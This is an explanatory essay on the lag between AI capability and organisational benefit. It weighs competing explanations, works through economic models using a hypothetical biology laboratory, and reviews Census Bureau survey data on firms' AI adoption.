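# Why Organisations Are Slow to Benefit from AI Automation, and How Much of the Delay Consultants or Embedded Engineers Can Remove

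## What the adoption lag is and three explanations for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write and run code, analyse data, search the literature and draft documents, but most organisations use them for only a small part of that. Economists call the gradual spread of a technology into everyday work diffusion, and it took decades for electric motors and computers. The speed of AI diffusion matters especially to research organisations, because much of their work is coding, analysis and writing.

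A hypothetical but ordinary biology laboratory pays for an AI subscription for each of its twelve members. The tool could write most of the group's analysis scripts, rerun an old analysis on new data and check a colleague's statistics, but the members use it to polish grant applications and shorten emails. Nobody has forbidden more ambitious uses. However, the scripts are on individual laptops, the tool cannot reach the server that holds the raw data, the one person who understands the analysis distrusts code written by anyone else, and nobody has a free week to sort this out. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) that 19% of people who used a paid ChatGPT Enterprise account at least monthly had never tried its data analysis feature, though some of them may have had no data to analyse.

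### The terms

Suppose each member of the laboratory works 40 hours a week, with 16 spent on code and data analysis, 6 on drafting, and 18 at the bench, in meetings and deciding what to try next. Suppose also that the tool, well used, halves the time for coding, analysis and drafting and does nothing for the rest. A member who uses it for all three would finish the week's work in 29 hours, and one who uses it only for drafting would need 37. If members fill the saved hours with more of the same mix of work, which is a generous assumption, their uplift (output with AI divided by output without it) is about 1.38 in the first case and 1.08 in the second.

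That possible gain of 38% is the laboratory's *capability ceiling*, the gain an organisation would get if it used today's AI tools as well as anyone can on its own mix of tasks. The 18 hours are its *task limit*, the part of the work that current AI does not speed up, however well people use it. The task limit shrinks as models improve, so a new release can raise a laboratory's ceiling even if the laboratory changes nothing. *Uptake* is how many people use the tools, for how many tasks, and how well. All twelve members use the tool, but only for one kind of task, so a survey that counted only users would put the laboratory at 100%.

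The *adoption lag* is the time between when a tool could benefit an organisation and when the organisation gets that benefit. Part of it is *organisational lag*, the delay that comes from habits, incentives, approvals, data, systems and workflows that nobody has yet changed to suit the tool. From outside, organisational lag is easy to confuse with the task limit, because in both cases a group has a subscription but gets little benefit from it. The two need different remedies. Training staff won't shorten an experiment that needs three weeks in an incubator, and a more capable model still can't read a server it has no access to.

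Buying a tool, using it and benefiting from it are separate steps, and many claims of rapid adoption are based only on buying. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this point in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They note that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. They also note that although a majority of American doctors reported using AI in a survey, much of that use was for transcription and similar tasks. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Firms' use is similarly limited, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports from Census data that 57% of the American firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

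### Electric motors, computers and tractors

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David's *Computer and Dynamo*, the working-paper version of a much-cited 1990 article, explained this by comparing computers with the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners who first went electric replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shaft, the belts and the multi-storey building. This saved a little fuel, but the large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work, in cheaper single-storey buildings. That meant building a new factory, so an owner with a serviceable old one had good reason to wait.

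In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, a conversation with Krugman, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson says that firms began to install electric motors in the 1880s and saw big productivity gains some 30 to 40 years later. A Goldman Sachs economist estimates that computers took about 15 years to appear clearly in the data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). Firms may even look less productive at first, because they are spending on training, data and reorganisation that has not yet produced returns. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

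How far the precedent applies to AI is disputed. Rebuilding a factory costs far more than rewriting a workflow, and AI, unlike a motor, may be able to help with the redesign. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a "fast diffusion" camp that argues from this difference that sufficiently able AI systems might learn on the job and clear their own deployment bottlenecks. The review concludes that present evidence is mixed, since people have taken up the tools at record speed but the economy as a whole shows little effect.

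Tractors spread through the American Wheat Belt in the late 1910s but needed two more decades to take over the Corn Belt, according to research by Daniel Gross of Harvard Business School that Rinehart (2026) recounts in *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*. Rinehart concludes that firms, like farms, must reorganise before they gain. But by his account, Corn Belt farmers were also waiting for a different tractor, because the early machines suited narrow uses and the cheap, versatile Farmall arrived later. Slow adoption can therefore come from slow adopters or from a tool that is not yet good enough for their work, and an observer cannot tell which from the adoption curve alone.

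### The tools still lack abilities that jobs need

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, attributes most of the delay to the tools. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do almost any intellectual job.) Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce it. He tried to have models tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and co-write essays. These are short, self-contained language tasks that a language model should be very good at, but he rated the results five out of ten.

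Patel's explanation is that the models do not learn on the job. A human editor notices what the audience likes, remembers corrections and improves over months. A model can pick up a user's preferences within a session but loses them by the next. Written instructions are a poor substitute, which Patel compares to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and handing a page of notes to the next. Summaries of earlier sessions fail too. His coding assistant would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

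Patel's experience is useful evidence because the tools disappointed him even though he has a strong incentive to succeed and no compliance department or committee to slow him down. But he is one person, he was using the models of mid-2025, and a hundred hours of tinkering may have got him far less than those models could do.

In a second essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) says that blaming slow diffusion is "cope" for missing capabilities. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI with a skilled worker's abilities would be easier to take on than a person because it could read a firm's entire message archive in minutes and the firm could copy one it had already vetted. If firms are not doing this on a vast scale, he concludes, the abilities must be missing.

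The essay describes a biologist who told Patel that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn that. Patel argues that nobody gains by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, and so on through the hundred things a person does in a day. An engineer could build the classifier, but it is worth building only if it saves more hours than it takes to make.

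If Patel is right, gains should come in jumps when models improve, and should differ more between tasks than between organisations. Well-run, eager firms should get stuck on much the same tasks as sluggish ones. Outside advisers should achieve little beyond what they can write down for the model. Patel gives a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI will be able to learn on the job as easily as a person.

### Organisations and institutions change slowly

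Narayanan and Kapoor expect a slow transition even if models keep improving quickly. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, their 2025 essay put the large economic effects decades away. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: new methods, products that use them, early adoption by individuals, and the adaptation of organisations, laws and norms. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, include among these limits the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably, the time users need to learn, and the time organisations need to restructure, as factories did when they adopted electricity. Some institutions hardly change at all. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

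AI as Normal Technology argues that earlier software has already sped up the parts of a workflow that are easy to speed up, so the parts AI now tackles are seldom the bottleneck. The actual bottlenecks are often regulation or other outside constraints. In science, competition may absorb the gains. If every group writes grant applications faster, all of them write more applications for the same pool of funding.

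Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) sharpened their argument in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, which draws on software development, where AI is furthest along. They describe the work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, and AI has compressed the middle layer. People still decide what to build, check the result and answer for it, which requires an understanding of the system that takes time to acquire. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models will not thin the outer layers, because once AI can make a given decision, everyone can use it for that, and human judgement moves on to harder decisions. Accountability is partly a choice, since societies can keep it in human hands by law even if the technical reasons for doing so disappear. On this view, some of the lag is a safeguard, and an adviser who removed it would do harm.

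Patel's comparison with hiring is the best challenge to this position, but it proves less than he wants. A brilliant new employee also has to wait for data access and follow the approval procedure, and cannot make cells divide faster. The comparison does count against the idea that organisations are slow to absorb any new source of skill, because they absorb new colleagues every month. Narayanan and Kapoor's own figures raise a similar difficulty. When OpenAI's GPT-5 began switching to the thinking mode automatically, use of that mode rose dramatically, so a change to the product overcame a barrier that a year of users' learning had barely reduced.

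*The Deployment Wall* (2026) supports the organisational account from management research. It argues that because nearly every firm can now buy the same leading models, differences in results must come from differences in "absorptive capacity", a firm's ability to recognise outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This inference is too quick, because firms also differ in their mix of tasks, and comparing firms will not show what holds all of them back.

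If Narayanan and Kapoor's account is right, gains should be slow and smooth, barely respond to model releases, and differ widely between organisations that have the same tools. AI as Normal Technology says that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. Evidence for or against it has to come from what happens inside organisations after deployment.

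### The ability is there and deployment is the shortage

In early 2026, OpenAI called the gap a "capability overhang" and treated it as an opportunity that people could seize at once. Its January report defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, while *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. More use would close the first gap even if nobody benefited.

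OpenAI's main evidence concerns use. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as much of the models' "thinking" as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. OpenAI's own employees averaged fifteen times as much as the typical subscriber. Thinking is measured by the amount of reasoning text the models generate, which OpenAI concedes is an imperfect proxy. It reflects how much work the model does, and some heavy users surely have jobs that involve harder questions. A wide spread between the median and the top 5% is also not peculiar to AI. The report also links heavier use of advanced features to larger time savings, but workers estimated those savings themselves, and people who get more out of a tool will naturally explore more of it.

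OpenAI earns money when people use its models more. Its report on the overhang also lists the programmes it offers governments for closing it, from skills certificates to cyber security. *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, by OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, presents the same gap as a product plan, with the company as the "operating system" for automation in business. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, attributed the problem to users giving AI tasks that are too small, such as a web search, or far too big, as Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reported. The technology analyst Benedict Evans is sceptical of such claims. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he argues that if most people cannot think of anything to do with the product on an average day, the product may be at fault.

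The claim may still be true despite this interest, and it can be checked. If the shortage is in deployment, the same model should yield much more as soon as someone trains the staff, connects the data and redesigns the task. Groups that get this help should do increasingly better than similar groups without it, within months and without a new model release.

### Who could remove the barrier?

Each explanation probably holds for some barriers, so it is more useful to take the barriers one at a time and ask who could remove each. Outside help may come from consultants, who diagnose problems, recommend changes and sometimes help carry them out, or from embedded engineers, who work inside a client's teams and build AI into their systems. Vendors call embedded engineers "forward-deployed engineers", and OpenAI has sent some to the tractor maker John Deere.

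| Who could remove it | Examples from the laboratory |
|---|---|
| An outside helper | Data on a server the tool cannot reach; scripts scattered over laptops; members who have never seen the tool do a full analysis |
| The organisation's own leaders | A rule against using AI on unpublished data; no time set aside for learning; no credit for shared tools |
| A better model, or a better product around it | Corrections that the tool forgets by the next session; results so unreliable that checking them takes as long as doing the work |
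| Nobody inside the organisation | An ethics board's timetable; the growth rate of cells; a queue for shared computing |

Many barriers need more than one of these. In the surveys Rinehart collected, managers blamed fragmented and poor data, separate IT systems, the difficulty of measuring results, and organisational change. A capable engineer could do most of the work on the data and systems, but only the leaders can give the necessary permission. An outsider could also set up ways to measure results. Changing who does what is the leaders' job, even if they pay for advice.

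The answers also go out of date. Patel judged in 2025 that a classifier for one laboratory's macrophages would cost more than it saved, so the biologist had to wait for a better model. As AI takes over more of the coding, such a classifier costs less to build, and a visiting engineer or one of the laboratory's own students could reasonably build it.

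## What economic models say about the size of the gap

The laboratory's possible gain of 38% came from arithmetic that computer designers have used since 1967, when Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share. The other parts take as long as before, which limits the overall speedup. The same reasoning applies to a research group with a fast coding tool and slow experiments. Economists' models also account for factors such as the cost of reorganising and the option of waiting for a better tool.

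### Amdahl's law

Call β the share of working time that went, before AI, to tasks the tool speeds up, and g the number of times faster the tool makes them. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1−β) + β/g hours, so uplift is

U = 1 / ((1−β) + β/g)

For the laboratory, β was 0.55 (22 hours out of 40) and g was 2, which gives an uplift of 1.38. As g grows, β/g shrinks towards zero and uplift approaches 1/(1−β), which for the laboratory is 2.22. A tool cannot raise uplift beyond that limit unless it also shortens the other 18 hours. Most of the gain comes early, so going from 8 times faster to 16 times faster would raise the laboratory's uplift by only 0.14.

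### How far one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed recipe, in which every project needs the same ratio of coding to everything else. Researchers have some freedom to change the recipe. When analysis becomes cheap, a group can get more out of data it already has, or simulate an experiment before paying for it. Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, allowed for this in a note of July 2026, using a standard formula from economics:

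U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

The new symbol, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people raise their use of one kind of work, relative to another, when its relative cost falls by 1%. Kwa compares strong complements to left and right shoes, where a second left shoe is no use alone, and substitutes to butter and margarine. At σ = 0 the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 it is undefined, but it approaches g^β as σ approaches 1.

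The formula also assumes that researchers split their hours between coding and other work in the way that produces the most research, both before and after they get the tool. This assumption matters a great deal. For example, a research group might spend half its time coding (β = 0.5) and get a tool that makes coding 8 times faster.

| σ | Uplift | Share of time then spent coding | Uplift if nobody re-divides their time | Uplift if coding were instant |
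|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 11% | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 26% | 1.78 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 2.83 | no limit |

At σ = 0, a member who still codes for 20 hours a week produces 8 times as much code but no more research, because the experiments and decisions that the code serves have not sped up. The member gets the uplift of 1.78 only by cutting coding to about four and a half hours and spending the rest of the week on the other work. Many things can prevent that shift. For example, a programmer cannot simply move to lab work, and Kwa mentions that people may keep coding because it has become more fun. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation in the whole economy, the remaining human tasks likewise hold back output more if workers are slow to move into them.

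Estimates of σ differ, and the most relevant one for research is indirect. If σ were zero and half of all time went on coding, a group's code output could at most double. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, from which Kwa infers that σ there is at least 0.5. (This figure measures output per day, whereas g in the example measures speed per hour.) The inference assumes that people allocate their time well. If they write more code because it has become easy to write, they could produce 8 times as much at any σ.

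For the economy as a whole, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines mostly find values below one, and they argue that σ between tasks must be lower still. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since the dot-com years, even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if cheap computing cannot replace the other things a business needs. Researchers can probably substitute analysis for experiments more easily than a carmaker can substitute software for steel, so 0.3 is probably low for research.

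A group can roughly estimate its own σ from timesheets. If the share of time spent on coding barely changes after coding becomes much faster, σ is near 1, and if the share falls sharply, σ is lower. This works only where people are free to shift their hours.

### Where the missing uplift goes

Now suppose only half of the group's staff use the tool, and they use it clumsily, so their coding goes 3 times faster instead of 8. At σ = 0, each user has an uplift of 1.5 and everyone else has 1, so the group averages 1.25, which is 0.53 below its ceiling of 1.78.

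Training and engineering can in principle recover all of that. Getting the rest of the staff to use the tool as clumsily as their colleagues do would raise the average to 1.5, a gain of 0.25. Bringing only the existing users up to an 8-fold speedup would raise it to 1.39, a gain of 0.14. Doing both would add 0.14 more than the two gains combined, because the new users would also get the better version. In this group, a short course for people who have never used the tool would raise the average more than expert help for those who already use it. If everyone already used the tool, only expert help could raise the average further.

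Even if code were free and instant, the group could complete at most twice as many projects as before, because the non-coding half of each project would still take as many hours. A better coding tool can therefore raise uplift from 1.78 to at most 2. Making the non-coding half 1.3 times faster would raise it from 1.78 to 2.24, about twice the gain from instant code. Better scheduling of shared instruments might achieve that without any AI.

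As σ rises, the ceiling rises faster than the group's actual performance. With half the staff at a 3-fold speedup, the group's uplift would be 1.30 at σ = 0.5 and 1.37 at σ = 1, against ceilings of 2.18 and 2.83. So the more easily research tasks can replace each other, the more of the benefit organisations would be leaving unused.

Other complications lower the figures. An 8-fold speedup may apply only to low-stakes code such as plotting scripts. If half of the coding time goes on higher-stakes code, which the tool only speeds up 2-fold, the ceiling at σ = 0 falls from 1.78 to 1.52. People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as Kwa's example of a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. The speedup on such extras is a poor guide to the speedup on work that the group needed anyway.

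Research also depends on inputs other than researchers' time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Kwa cites, suggests that the pace of AI research may depend on researchers' effective speed to the power 0.55 and the amount of computing to the power 0.45. If so, making researchers 1.78 times as fast would make research only about 1.37 times as fast with the same amount of computing. A biology laboratory with only one microscope is limited in the same way, though nobody has estimated by how much.

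### Weak links and O-rings

Economists have a name for the tasks that hold the rest back. Jones and Tonetti call them weak links, and assume that every task in the economy is essential, so that unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. They then ask what would happen if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks earn a share s of national income, output rises by a factor of

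(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American output. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, making everything that software does infinitely productive would raise output by about 2%. Making half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of output, infinitely productive would raise output by about 18% if σ is 0.3.

These numbers are so small partly because the calculation assumes that nobody moves to other work. The formula for the research group with instant coding differs only in assuming that the freed hours go to the remaining tasks, which changes the exponent from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). For a group that spends half its time coding, at σ = 0.5, uplift is 4 with this move and 2 without it. The 18% is therefore a low estimate of the eventual gain, but a more reasonable one for the period before people find other work.

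Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their machines kept improving, at least 87% of private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Growth came mostly from using machines for more tasks. The estimate is shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks were automated in each decade, a measurement they call heroic, and the loss falls to 57% with σ at 0.1. Still, a research group that uses AI to write plotting scripts would gain more from finding a second use for it than from finding a faster way to plot.

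In research, the obvious weak link is judgement. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that today's desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than those of the 1970s, but their users' productivity has not grown in proportion. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones expects large gains only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

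How soon that will happen is disputed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even Jones's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, assumes automation will arrive too late. It expects growth of at least 30% a year by then. The disagreement is mostly about when the last weak links will disappear, and until then a research group still has to deal with the ones it has.

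An organisation's own procedures can be weak links too. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, lists organisational and political change among the possible limits on growth. Under Amdahl's law, a six-week approval limits the overall speedup just as a six-week experiment does, but someone can shorten the approval.

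These models are also commonly called O-ring models, after the rubber seal that failed in cold weather and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker has a fixed amount of time and, when a machine takes over a task, can spend the freed hours on the remaining tasks.

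Suppose a researcher divides 40 hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it, and the quality of the project is the product of the four. If a machine takes over one task, the researcher can spend 13.3 hours on each of the others instead of 10. The project then improves even if the machine does its task only 42% as well as the researcher did. A second task is worth automating only if the machine reaches 59% of the researcher's original quality, and a third only if it matches that quality. So whether to automate a task depends on which others are already automated.

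Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that the remaining human tasks become more valuable, so pay can rise as automation spreads. They argue that the usual indices, which average how exposed each task in a job is to AI, will exaggerate how many workers AI displaces. Estimates of an organisation's ceiling need the same caution. Knowing that AI can do 60% of a laboratory's tasks is of little use without also knowing which of the remaining tasks hold up the work.

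### Why gains may come in jumps

The formulas so far treat each task as a separate number of hours. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also considers the order of tasks. Its example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist could have AI do the three middle steps one at a time and check its output after each, or have it do all three in a chain and check only at the end. The chain saves two checks but is more likely to fail, because every step has to succeed.

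Suppose, as an invented example, that each middle step takes two hours by hand, that a check takes an hour regardless of how many steps it covers, and that a failed check means starting the chain again. The three steps take six hours by hand. If the AI gets each step right half of the time, no arrangement takes less than six hours. If the AI does all three steps with one check at the end, the work takes 2.9 hours on average at 70% accuracy per step and 1.4 hours at 90%. Improving the AI from 20% to 50% therefore saves the data scientist no time, while improving it from 50% to 70% cuts the time by about half.

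The jump requires the group to change how it works. If the data scientist still checks every step when the AI is 90% reliable, the work takes 3.3 hours instead of 1.4. A usage survey would show this person using AI for everything it can do, but more than half of that time goes to checks that are no longer worth making. The delay is purely organisational, much like that of the early electric factories that kept the overhead shaft.

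Demirer and colleagues also separate a short run, in which a firm takes its existing jobs as given, from a long run, in which it can redraw them. If a data manager fetches the data and an analyst does the rest, a chain that runs from data to report spans two jobs, and the firm cannot use it until it changes who does what. They matched lists of work tasks to records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Consistent with their economic model, people were more likely to give a step to AI when they also gave it the neighbouring steps, and workflows made less use of AI when the steps suited to it were scattered. For many occupations they had a language model put the tasks in order, but the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had ordered. The data show which steps people give to AI, but not how much time this saves.

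Patel's view that the tools lack abilities implies that gains should jump when models improve. The chain model also produces jumps, but only in groups that drop the old checks and hand-offs. A jump after a release therefore doesn't show which explanation for the lag is right. Comparing similar groups after the same release is a better test. If gains jump in one group but not the other, the AI model was good enough for both.

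### Why productivity may dip first

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how the work of dropping old checks, connecting data and training people distorts productivity figures. A firm's accounts record a computer purchase as an investment, but when staff spend months redesigning a workflow that will benefit the firm for years, the accounts record only their wages.

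Suppose ten researchers normally complete 20 analyses a year. In the first year of adopting AI, they spend a tenth of their time building a pipeline and learning to use the tool, and complete 18. Their measured productivity falls by 10%, although they worked as hard as before and also produced a pipeline. From the second year on, they complete 23 analyses a year. Measured productivity is now 15% above its starting level, but this overstates the gain because it counts the researchers as the only input and leaves out the pipeline. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises above its old level, roughly in the shape of a J.

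Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error as a formula. For each type of capital, true productivity growth minus measured growth equals

(λ/z − 1) × (investment's share of output) × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here λ/z is the full value of what a firm builds for each dollar of recorded investment. If it equals one, there is no hidden investment and no error in measured growth. If it is above one, measured growth is too low early in a technology's life, when firms raise their investment faster than their capital stock grows, and too high later, when the stock grows faster than investment. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate.

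Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated λ/z from stock market values, reasoning that investors pay for hidden assets even when accountants ignore them. Among American listed companies, each dollar of research and development capital was associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value. After adjusting for hidden assets connected with computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. They found only small effects from AI itself at that date. The method assumes that share prices are right, so it would count monopoly profits or investor enthusiasm as hidden investment.

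Economists have since looked for such dips in manufacturing data. The idea is easy to abuse, because a failed project and a promising one look the same during the dip, and a consultant can always tell a disappointed client that the benefits are still to come. But the model attributes the dip to the building of an asset, so the client can check whether that asset exists. If a year of lower output has produced neither a working pipeline nor staff who can use one, the group has lost a year's work.

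### When it pays to wait

A pipeline built around this year's model may be obsolete next year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a theoretical paper by a venture investor, compares three choices for a firm. It can deploy AI now, at a cost it cannot recover, and its system will then capture only a fraction ρ of later model improvements. It can wait at no cost until it has seen the next generation of models. Or it can run a small pilot, which earns nothing directly, but what the firm learns makes a later deployment more valuable.

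Suppose integrating a tool takes a group 12 weeks of staff time, and today's tool saves 10 weeks in the first year. A tailored system gains a quarter of the improvement in next year's tool, while a modular one, which lets the group swap models easily, gains 80%. A pilot takes 2 weeks of staff time and raises later savings by a quarter. The table shows the net weeks saved over two years.

| Savings from next year's tool | Deploy now, tailored | Deploy now, modular | Pilot, then deploy | Wait, then deploy |
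|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 8.5 | 9.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 weeks | 10.5 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| 30 weeks | 13 | 24 | 23.5 | 18 |

When tools improve slowly, the group should deploy at once. When they improve quickly, waiting is worth more than a tailored deployment (18 weeks against 13), even though AI is then worth more to the group. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. It occurs when the installed system captures little of the later progress (a low ρ) and the later deployment is likely to be profitable. Uncertainty about the next model also favours waiting and piloting over deployment, because an uncommitted group can still decline to deploy if the new model disappoints.

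The model uses no data, and its structure makes waiting look better than it is. It has only two dates, and no better technology is expected after the second. Real organisations face the same choice again the following year, and one that always waits for the next AI model never deploys anything. The economic model also leaves out competitors, who may not wait.

It also leaves out the firm's option to discard its system and start again. If integration took 6 weeks instead of 12, the group in the bottom row could deploy now, discard the work after a year and integrate the new tool from scratch. That would save 28 weeks, compared with 24 from waiting. In general, integration is worth doing now if, before the next model arrives, it saves more time than it took, even if none of the work can be reused.

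The usual reply to the case for waiting is that some early work remains useful with better models. *Automating AI Safety*, a post about using AI coding agents for AI safety research, argues that integrating better models into real projects will take time whenever they arrive, so groups should build the infrastructure and gain the experience beforehand. It quotes Greenblatt's guess that safety researchers might lose half the benefit of much more capable AI to integration delays and similar obstacles. Its suggestions include documentation that agents can search, ready-made environments where an agent can vary an experiment without touching the code that evaluates it, and tests of how well agents handle the field's own software.

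Some of this work would probably carry over to later models better than the rest. Clear documentation helps any future model. So does a set of tests drawn from the group's own tasks, which also lets the group judge within a day whether a new release is worth adopting. The post also recommends guides to the mistakes that models make with particular software packages, but its examples came from Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, and later models will not make all of the same mistakes. In Tewari's terms, the documentation and tests raise ρ, while the cost of listing one model's errors is not recoverable.

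*Automating AI Safety* also argues for postponing some research. A group that expects AI to speed up a large engineering-heavy project could write the proposal now and do smaller projects first. Completing ten small projects in six months and then the large one in two months is better than spending seven months on the large one alone. This is consistent with preparing early, because the group postpones work that a better agent will do faster and still does the work that will let it use that agent.

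### What an outsider can change

An outside helper can most easily change the number of users and the speedup each one gets. In the example, these two factors account for the whole gap between 1.25 and 1.78. An engineer who closed that gap for a group of ten would add the output of about five people before AI, so a full year of the engineer's time would pay for itself within months. For a group of two, the gain would be the output of about one person, and the engineer would only break even in the first year. Small research groups therefore have more reason to want help that many groups can share, such as courses or common tools.

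Outsiders can also lower the fixed cost of integration. An engineer who has already connected ten laboratories' servers to an AI tool should need less time for the eleventh. The lower cost also shortens the time to break even, which weakens the case for waiting. But a heavily tailored system may have the opposite effect and tie the client to a model that is about to be superseded.

A helper may also speed up learning. Suppose the example group would climb steadily from 1.25 to 1.78 over two years on its own, but in six months with help. The help would add a little under five months' worth of pre-AI output per researcher over the two years. This gain happens only once if the ceiling stays where it is, but every substantially better model raises the ceiling and starts another climb, so help that teaches a group to adapt is worth more than help that only installs the current tool.

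In the short run, an outsider can do little to change the mix of tasks or σ. The share of time a biology group spends at the bench depends on the questions it studies, and how far extra analysis can replace extra experiments is largely a fact about the field. Over several years, the group's leaders can change the mix by hiring technicians, buying a second instrument or taking up questions that existing data can answer. An adviser can suggest these changes, but they amount to a different research programme. If a vendor promises a threefold gain to a group that spends half its time coding, the group should ask which of its other work will also go faster, or which experiments the extra analysis will replace.

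## Surveys and usage records of how far AI has spread in firms

How much an outside helper can add depends on how many people already use a tool and how well they use it. Surveys can count users if everyone agrees on what counts as use, but they provide little information about skill. A vendor's records are a better measure of how heavily people use its product, but they cover only its own customers. Nearly all of this evidence concerns commercial firms, so a research group has to ask which kind of firm it most resembles before applying it.

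### The Census Bureau's 2026 supplement

The US Census Bureau runs the largest of these surveys. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million employers outside farming, in six panels that each answer every twelve weeks for a year. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the survey included a supplement on AI, which covered 15 business functions, the tasks employees use AI for, the changes firms had made to use it, and other firms' reasons for not using it (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026).

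About 117,000 businesses answered the U.S. Census Bureau's survey, roughly one in ten of those it approached. Firms that did not answer may differ from those that did, and researchers cannot tell from the survey alone in which direction. The Bureau estimates that the survey takes the average respondent nine minutes, so most people probably answer from memory.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper by Kathryn Bonney and five other economists that accompanies the data, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. For example, if nine firms have 10 employees each, a tenth has 110, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 55% of employees work for a firm that does. The 32% is not the share of Americans who use AI at work, because all of a firm's employees count even if only one of them uses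 it.

Large firms use AI most, but firms with one to four employees use it slightly more than those with five to nine. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, averages six successive rounds of the survey up to early October 2026. In these averages, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, as did 33.5% of those with 100 to 249. The rate was 21.1% among firms with five to nine employees and 23.3% among those with one to four. A firm of three people has no IT department to set up a tool, but it also doesn't need a committee's approval to use one.

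A firm's sector matters about as much as its size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in the round that ended on 3 May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail, and 19.8% of all firms. During the supplement, use reached 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services (which include commercial laboratories). Work in these sectors is largely reading, writing, calculating and coding, so the task limit explains part of the pattern. It cannot explain all of it, because more than six in ten firms in the information sector did not use AI for anything at the end of 2025, although nearly all of them must have had documents to write.

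Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Bureau's list. The most common uses were in sales and marketing (52% of all adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, sourcing and distribution were the least common. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, which produces text or images, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, about half for finding information and 47% for analysing documents.

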